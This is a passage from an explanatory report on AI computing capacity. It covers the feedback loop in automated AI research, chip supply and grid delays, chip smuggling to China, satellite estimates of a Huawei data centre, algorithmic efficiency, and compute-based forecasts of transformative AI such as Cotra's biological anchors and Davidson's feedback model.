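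They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's staff reported that its AI made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear. Fourfold growth over 16 points works out at about that rate. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to grow roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

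At 9 per cent, a one-point improvement would eventually lead to another 0.6 points, then 0.35 more, and so on, bringing the total to about 2.4 points. The loop would therefore more than double the effect of an improvement from elsewhere, such as a larger training run, but would fade without further outside improvements.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only 4 per cent a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent.

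The loop also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it. The estimate of 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, so the latest models could already have a larger effect.

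### Whether limited compute would stop it

AI researchers need computing capacity to test their ideas. Suppose people spend four weeks of a ten-week project thinking and programming, and six weeks waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project would still take 6.4 weeks, so research would be only about 1.6 times as fast. But if better analysis also made half the experiments unnecessary, the project would take 3.4 weeks and research would be almost three times as fast.

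The important question is therefore whether good thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, compute and researchers' work could replace each other fairly easily. In the version that accounted for the growing size of the leading models, compute and researchers' work were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold back research however many AI researchers there were.

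Data from four companies over ten years can't settle the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves limits on compute for training and experiments to later work, so it doesn't address the matter.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). Some new algorithms may therefore be of little use without larger training runs. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 would double capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further would have no effect.

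However, developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different ones.

AI might also use up the easy improvements. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found some easy improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People's progress slowed much less as they spent more. A software loop could therefore produce a burst of progress that ends when only problems that AI can't solve remain.

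If a lack of experiments did hold back AI researchers, developers would be willing to pay much more for chips. Rents and orders would then rise, even though the original cause was an improvement in software.

### From a tool order to a productivity figure

The most advanced chip factories use lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has said that delivery takes roughly 12 to 18 months. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared average construction times for factories started between 1990 and 2020, but individual factories vary widely. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years to reach production.

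Data-centre operators can build while chipmakers are preparing their factories, so these delays can overlap. Getting electricity may take longer than either. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks the time from an American power plant's application for a grid connection to the start of its operation. Data centres apply through separate procedures, but they often need new plants or power lines before they can run at full capacity.

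| Step | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of an advanced lithography machine | 12–18 months | ASML |
| Construction of a chip factory, to first production | 22 months in Taiwan, 24 in the United States | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Processing of an advanced wafer | 14–20 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Packaging and testing | about 6 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association |
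| Construction of a data centre, to 1 gigawatt | 1–3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | nearly 5 years for plants completed in 2023 | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| Adoption, to a noticeable effect on a firm | more than 3 years for most firms | Cunningham and colleagues |
| First official productivity estimate | 5–6 weeks after the quarter ends | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
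| First revision | about a month later | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The packaging figure is for ordinary chips, and AI chips take longer to test. The adoption figure comes from a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Suppose TSMC orders a machine in January 2027 for a factory that already has room for it. On these figures, the first finished chips would arrive between about June 2028 and January 2029, plus installation time. If a data centre were ready and customers used the chips productively at once, the effect could appear in official statistics about four months later. If firms took three years to reorganise their work, it would appear between late 2031 and spring 2032.

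Only the effect of additional chips takes this long. A better model can run on existing hardware from the day it is released, and many firms have already started adopting AI. Publication adds very little delay, though early figures can change a lot. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also revises several years of GDP data every September.

Random variation in growth causes a longer delay. If yearly productivity growth normally has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the number of years needed for an average increase to stand out from the old trend is about:

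(1.645 × 1.5 ÷ increase in growth)²

Here 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that marks the 95th percentile. An extra 1 percentage point would take about six years to stand out, while an extra 3 points would usually stand out within a year. The executives in the survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or just under 0.5 points a year. An effect of that size would take more than 20 years to detect in national figures alone.

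### The productivity J-curve

New technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Firms have to retrain staff, organise their data and redesign how they work. This is investment, but statisticians count little of it, so the firms appear to use more labour without producing more.

Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of services a year. It moves ten employees to a project that will reorganise the business around AI, and its output falls to $9 million. If the project creates $1 million of lasting value, the company is as productive as before, but measured productivity has fallen by 10 per cent. Later the project ends and the same 100 people produce $12 million. Measured productivity then rises by 33 per cent, although the true increase is 20 per cent.

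Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting hidden investment related to computers and software would have raised the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

People could use the J-curve to explain away disappointing figures indefinitely, so it needs its own test. Uncounted investment would hide 1 percentage point of American growth in a given year only if it rose by about 1 per cent of GDP from the year before. That is an extra $320 billion of training, reorganisation and similar work, and hiding another point the next year would take a further increase of about the same size. Firms could hardly do that much without many employees spending their time on it, which surveys could detect. Uncounted investment could therefore plausibly hide a small gain in 2026, but not explosive growth.

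Electricity and computers both took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first large power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half by 1920. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

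Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by almost 3 per cent a year until 2004, when growth slowed again. The acceleration began about 25 years after the microprocessor went on sale.

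AI could spread faster because it runs on computers and networks that firms already have. An AI agent that can use ordinary office software may also require less reorganisation than an electric motor did, though firms would still have to decide who checks its work and who is responsible for its mistakes. If AI can do whole jobs, five or ten years seems a more reasonable guess than 40 for how long a large effect would take. The delay would probably be more like the computer's if AI can only help with parts of jobs.

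### Deliberate delays

AI companies can also slow progress on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks to improve its safeguards, and announced a further pause in September, with no fixed end. The compute used to train leading models doubles about every five months, so a two-week delay would leave it about 6 per cent below its trend. Estimates of training compute aren't accurate enough to show such a small difference. A pause of several months would be visible in training runs and model releases, but not in the output of chips ordered long before. The developer could use the idle chips to serve more customers, which might raise its revenue.

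A company that withholds a finished model has already used the compute to train it. According to press reports, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Such a decision delays the model's effect on revenue and adoption, but the company can still learn from the model. Public measures of AI's abilities would then be too low.

Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance to data centres led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that companies had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. That sum is about 12 per cent of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have slowed the build-out only a little. Some of the companies probably moved their projects elsewhere.

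A shortage of grid connections would first slow the growth of working capacity. Chip sales could stay high for several quarters, while customers stored chips or waited for power, before orders fell. Companies that built their own gas power stations would avoid much of the delay. Weak demand would also slow the growth of working capacity. Rents are the best way to distinguish the two causes, because a power shortage should raise the rent on chips already running, while weak demand should lower it.

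Export controls mainly affect where computing capacity is. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for that market. H20s made up about 30 per cent of the AI chips Nvidia sold in the previous quarter, but only about 3 per cent of their computing capacity, assuming its other older chips were H100s and H200s. A ban could therefore greatly reduce the number of chips sold while hardly changing total capacity. While other buyers are waiting for chips, Nvidia can also use the same packaging and memory to supply those buyers.

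Controls on chip-making tools take longer to have an effect, because a factory can keep using the machines it already has. The controls would reduce China's future capacity to make advanced chips and could push its developers to put more effort into efficient algorithms.

| Delay | Slows | Leaves mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Training compute, new models | Chip output, construction, revenue from existing models |
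| Withheld model | Revenue and adoption, public test results | Chip output, compute already used, research inside the company |
| Shortage of power or sites | Working capacity, and chip orders later | Chip sales at first, algorithmic progress |
| Export controls on chips | Computing capacity in the restricted country | World chip output while other buyers are waiting |
| Export controls on tools | Future factory capacity in the restricted country | Existing factories, capacity elsewhere |

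## How the figures can hide or mislead

Export controls make chip figures less reliable because they give some buyers and dealers a reason to hide where chips go. Analysts can also make honest mistakes, such as counting chips that don't have electricity yet or missing an improvement in AI that needed no new chips. These errors can make AI's progress look slower or faster than it is.

### Smuggled chips

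Smuggling makes national estimates of computing capacity too low for China and too high for other countries, but it hardly affects estimates of the world total. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue, which includes a chip sold to a Malaysian company whether the chip stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shanghai.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but a third of China's.

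The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists believe dealers diverted, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

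Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It thinks between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged shipments reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at the highest detection rate and 2 million at the lowest.

The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with 530,000 for the first.

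Other researchers have produced similar figures, but not independently. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. Epoch AI's second method follows CNAS's, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure. Epoch AI's total for the two years to the end of 2025 is 23 per cent higher than the analyst's in chips, but 47 per cent higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more of the powerful Blackwells.

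Customs records provide a better check on smuggling, because the exports one country records should roughly match the imports its trading partner records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The equipment in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the money may have bought ordinary servers, and the two countries may record goods in transit differently. Smuggling through other countries would add to the total.

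Dealers can also mislabel their goods, so tracing individual shipments finds very little. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped the routes restricted chips take to China but found only $13.4 million of Nvidia processors passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of the paperwork gave suspiciously round values or left out the weight.

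Loan documents can reveal equipment that customs forms don't show. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found that a Shanghai company had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral, and they traced the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte later said it had shipped the rack legally to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Borrowers have good reason to describe their collateral accurately, but this method finds only equipment that someone has borrowed against.

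National electricity statistics are little help in detecting smuggled chips. A data centre with 660,000 H100s would need about 0.9 gigawatts, and if smugglers' customers spread that many chips across many sites, the extra demand would not stand out in a country as large as China.

### Chinese production

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, but this has little effect on estimates of the world total. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei produced twice that much, world output would be only about 3 per cent higher.

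Counting the wafers that Chinese factories process would miss many of Huawei's chips. According to SemiAnalysis, researchers and US officials who examined Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips found dies made by TSMC in every one. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite American sanctions.

Memory is a better check on Chinese production, because Huawei can't finish an AI chip without it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply it in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said the company can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware). A large hidden surplus therefore seems unlikely.

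Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, usually legally, without any chip crossing the border. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and estimates the computing capacity available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million, while Epoch AI places roughly 10 per cent in China.

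### Measuring Horinger from space

Official information about Chinese data centres is so incomplete that the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for them as lower bounds. Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. With further details from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, their method runs as follows:

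1. Find the buildings that could hold AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers. AI servers use far more power in a given space than ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye excluded that zone. This left four completed buildings.
2. Estimate the power from the cooling. The type, size and number of cooling units suggest that the four buildings can support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
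3. Allow for empty racks. Data centres in the area reportedly fill about 76 per cent of their racks, which reduces the figure to about 216 megawatts.
4. Check which buildings are running. Water vapour above the cooling towers, coloured blurs from turning fans and parked cars all suggest activity. Three buildings passed, with 170 megawatts between them.
5. Infer which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total.

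The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Part of the uncertainty comes from the cooling equipment, whose capacity can vary by up to a factor of two with fan speed, according to TechSpot. Other equipment at the site supports the power estimate of 286 megawatts. The electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

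The chips are harder to check because they don't show up in satellite images. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same power, so the same three buildings could have a capacity of about 200,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had filled them with smuggled Blackwells. The fifth step also relies on Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, so the result isn't an independent check on those sales.

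Huawei had publicly announced the Horinger campus, so researchers knew where to look. An undeclared data centre would be harder to find, although a large one would need obvious cooling equipment. A country would need about 25 sites like Horinger to conceal 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Smaller installations inside ordinary office or factory buildings would be much easier to miss.

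### Chips that aren't working yet

Chip sales overstate working capacity, especially when buyers have to wait for electricity or buildings. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a four-month delay means that about 26 per cent of all chips sold are not yet running, and an eight-month delay raises that to about 46 per cent.

If the delay between selling chips and putting them to work lengthens, working capacity grows more slowly than the stock sold. A constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate. If the delay rose from four to eight months over a year in which the stock sold grew 2.5-fold, working capacity would grow only about 1.8-fold. Observers could detect the difference by checking whether data centers' fans are turning and how much metered power they use. At Horinger, one building was largely complete in February 2025, but Epoch AI saw no convincing signs of full operation until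 May 2026.

Data centers are sometimes ready before their chips have been bought. SemiAnalysis expected xAI to have space for the chips at its Colossus 2 site before it had raised the money to buy them. A researcher who estimated the number of chips from such a site's power capacity would overestimate it.

Even a running chip rarely works at its peak speed. Meta reported that it used 38 to 43 per cent of its H100s' peak speed when it trained Llama 3, a large language model, in 2024. This affects growth in computing only if the percentage changes. An increase from 30 to 40 per cent, for example, would produce a third more computing from the same chips. If operators had too little work for their chips, the price of renting chips should fall, as explained earlier.

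### Orders and announcements

Orders are less reliable than sales, because customers order too much during shortages. A cloud company that needs 100,000 chips and expects its suppliers to deliver half of what it orders would order 200,000. If every customer does the same, order books double without any increase in demand. In 2001 the network-equipment maker Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory after its customers' orders collapsed.

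Double ordering of AI chips is hard to measure because suppliers don't publish their orders by customer. Two ways to detect it are visiting data centres, as TSMC has done in America, and comparing orders with deliveries. A supplier whose order book is growing much faster than its customers' power supply probably has some orders those customers will never need.

Announced data centres are even weaker evidence. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, but by June 2025 journalists could confirm that only seven were under construction or had won contracts for AI computing, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Some of the other 32 may have started later, so the failure rate is probably below 82 per cent. The developers hoped to install about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, which the United States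 did not then allow Nvidia to sell to them.

Even a plausible plan to install chips may depend on another company's output. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make, according to TechNode (2026). Counting those chips as Chinese capacity now would be a mistake, and could lead to counting them again when Huawei delivers them.

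Careful researchers can also double-count chips that already exist. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips both under Oracle and under "other" owners. The error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, to its total for chip owners. Comparing that total with its separate estimate of chip sales would expose this kind of error.

### Better AI without more chips

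Algorithmic efficiency can change the outlook far more than any of these counting errors. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average.

In the earlier example, computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 7.5-fold. The table combines the same growth in computing capacity with other estimates of efficiency growth, assuming that developers use a constant share of their chips for training.

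| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Effective compute after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | For comparison | 2.5× | 16× |
| 1.5× | Small models | 3.75× | 53× |
| 2.5× | Large models | 6.25× | 244× |
| 3× | Cunningham and colleagues' main assumption | 7.5× | 422× |
| 10× | A high estimate | 25× | about 15,600× |

After three years, forecasts of effective compute based on the highest and lowest estimates of efficiency gains differ by a factor of about 300. The uncertainty in most of Epoch AI's chip counts is only a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so better chip counts would do little to improve these forecasts. Even if the chip stock stopped growing, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would raise effective compute 27-fold in three years.

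The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains apply equally to models of every size. This is doubtful because the estimates for small and large models differ.

Researchers can measure efficiency directly by training models with old and new methods on the same chips and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same test score. But they can do this only with published methods, and the leading companies keep their newest ones secret. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of efficiency inside those companies among the biggest unknowns.

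### AI used inside the companies that make it

A developer can use its best model for months before selling it. During that time, revenue, adoption and public test results reflect an older model. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, a model six months ahead of the public one is trained with about 2.7 times as much effective compute, or five times as much if growth is 25-fold a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves reported two of the figures given earlier, the fourfold gain in staff productivity at Anthropic and the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding. These figures are useful because almost nobody else has access to the information, but they aren't independent. Each company decided what to measure and what to publish, and both raise money from investors who want to see rapid progress. A company worried about regulation could instead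 have a motive to publish less.

OpenAI's figure also measures an input, and would rise even if much of the AI-written code were useless. Anthropic's depends on people's judgement of their own work, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose the tasks on which experienced programmers could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved a great deal, so the 19 per cent is out of date, but the experiment is a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

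Outsiders can look for developers whose computing capacity grows much faster than their revenue. The extra capacity might be running AI systems that do research, but it might equally be training a larger model or serving free users. Outsiders can't tell which without the developer's own records.

### Who gains from a misleading figure

Nvidia earns the same revenue from a chip whether the buyer uses it or sells it to a smuggler, so it has little financial reason to find out which happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that racks like the one in Shanghai, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a customer within four days of Megaspeed's founding, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

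Buyers may exaggerate their plans so that they get chips, land or a grid connection before rivals do. Local media said the Shanghai site was designed for up to 800,000 servers, but the loan documents cover only a small amount of equipment.

Governments have reasons to prefer certain figures. China's government appears to want data centres to use up surplus wind and solar power, according to Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026). Local officials could satisfy that policy by approving buildings, even if few chips arrive. American officials look more successful if few restricted chips reach China. In 2025 they thought about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had done so. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 alone is almost seven times as high, though the officials may have counted only the cases they could confirm.

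Once a government uses a measure in a rule, companies have a reason to change the measure without changing much else. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American limits on chip performance, and began work on another chip after the government restricted the H20. Companies could respond similarly to a rule about large data centres. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. If a law used that distance and applied only above 100 megawatts, a company could avoid it by building two 90-megawatt sites 11 kilometres apart and connecting them by optical fibre.

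### Better reporting and its costs

Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian customers and share its checks on them. That would help officials find suspicious buyers, but paperwork alone is easy to get around. Gigabyte had obtained its export permits and a promise from its customer not to resell the rack. Physical inspections are more reliable, and Nvidia discovered the shortfall at Megaspeed through its own count. But inspections cost more, require access to private buildings and work only if inspectors check serial numbers, since a company could otherwise borrow chips for the inspection.

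Stopping trade is a cruder alternative. After the United States tightened its licensing rules in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The pause would delay legitimate data centres as well as smugglers.

Customs agencies could give AI servers their own product code and regularly compare records with their trading partners, which would make gaps like the one between China's and Malaysia's records easier to interpret. But agreeing on an international code would take years, and officers would still have to open boxes to catch false labels.

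Data-centre operators could report each quarter how many chips they have installed and how much power those chips used. Comparing the two figures would reveal idle equipment, and auditors could check the reported power use against electricity bills. Operators should list planned sites separately, much as Epoch AI already records whether each AI supercomputer in its database is running and how likely it is to exist. Operators would object that the figures help competitors and make their sites easier to attack. Publishing only national totals, after a delay of a few months, would address most of these concerns, but outsiders could then not check individual sites.

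Cunningham and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish three things they could feasibly share: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The spending figures would be the easiest to audit and the share of advances the hardest, because companies would have to decide who deserves credit when an AI suggests an idea and a person makes it work. Figures on algorithmic improvement could reveal a lead a company wanted to keep secret, so developers might agree to report them only to an outside auditor, who would publish an industry average. But an average would conceal a sudden acceleration at a single company, which is one of the things a government would most want to know about.

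## How forecasters use compute and chip data

Most quantitative forecasts of transformative AI combine an estimate of how much effective compute developers will have in a given year with an estimate of how much they would need to build it. Forecasters can check the first estimate within a few years against data on chips, spending and algorithms, but they can't check the second until a developer builds such a system.

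### Cotra's estimate from the human brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report asked when a developer would be able to afford the compute to train a transformative model. Epoch AI, which published a guide to the report, divides her calculation into four parts: the compute needed with the algorithms of 2020, later improvements in algorithms, the price of compute, and the most that anyone would spend on one training run. Training becomes affordable when:

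spending × operations per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020 = operations needed with 2020 algorithms

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training the model would take 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms had since become 100 times as efficient and a dollar bought 10^20 operations, training would cost $10 billion.

Cotra used the human brain to estimate how many operations the model would need. She made six estimates, called biological anchors, and weighted each. Three of them assume a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a brain. They differ in how much data the network must process before it is clear whether a change to it has improved performance.

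| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed (central estimate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's calculations from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, up to 17 minutes of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-like network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-like network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
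| All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| All six estimates are much too low | – | 10% |

Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that figure to double every two years up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. For the United States in 2026, that limit would be about $320 billion. At her growth rate, spending would reach it in the early 2040s.

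In Cotra's model, the probability that training transformative AI would be affordable was about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. She chose 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, and moved it to 2040 two years later.

### Where the growth rates went wrong

Many critics attacked the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted them and expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the anchors mattered less than the critics thought. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-like network that needs hours or days of experience.

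The larger error was in the growth rates. The retrospective cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data and found that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of three. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 per cent a year.

Cotra based that figure mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly test improvements to a system that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and it has been faster at the frontier than in her example. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

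Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra's spending forecast to have been close, and she did foresee the boom. But she expected spending growth to slow after 2025, and the hyperscalers' capital expenditure was on course to grow by 87 per cent in 2026. To show how much each rate matters, the table gives the time effective compute would take to grow a trillionfold at Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 and at the rates in Crox's review.

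| Growth rates | Physical compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× | 31 |
| Cotra's, with faster algorithms | 1.9× | 3× | 5.6× | 16 |
| Cotra's, with faster physical growth | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.8× | 18 |
| Crox's review | 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting either rate alone removes 13 to 15 years. Algorithmic progress was therefore the larger error, but not by much.

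Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for using single values for such uncertain rates. If she had used ranges, the model would have given more weight to early dates. The same criticism applies to the corrected forecast, because estimates of algorithmic progress still vary from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

### A panel's answers on chips and spending

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast existential risks and some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's figures and Epoch AI's estimates at the time.

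| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Epoch AI's estimate by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Already above both |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million, but under $100 million |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | – |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | – |
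| Halving time of the compute a task needs | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.75 years |

The superforecasters made their forecasts two years after Cotra's report and for dates a year earlier than hers, but events still overtook two of the forecasts within months. Many of the superforecasters had estimated current costs and added a modest increase. An 8.4-year doubling time means spending grows by less than 9 per cent a year.

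Part of the disagreement came from how the questions were worded. The question about chip prices was about the retail price at launch, while Cotra assumed large buyers pay only a third to a half as much. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap in operations per dollar. The question about algorithms was also narrower than Cotra's, because it covered only image recognition.

Cotra's model, run with the superforecasters' inputs, gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI and a 35 per cent chance of it by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly for the chance by 2070, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. They evidently didn't accept the rest of the model. Their direct answer was also based on a demanding definition, in which world output has to grow by more than 15 per cent in a year.

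### Davidson adds feedback

Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms would improve at steady rates. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson made both rates depend on research spending, which grows as AI becomes more valuable. He also let AI do part of that research. If AI took over 20 per cent of the tasks in AI research and people moved to the other 80 per cent, each remaining task would get 25 per cent more labour. Davidson estimated that automating 20 per cent of the tasks would speed up research by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40 per cent by about 1.8.

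His main question was how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them:

duration = gap in effective compute ÷ speed at which effective compute grows

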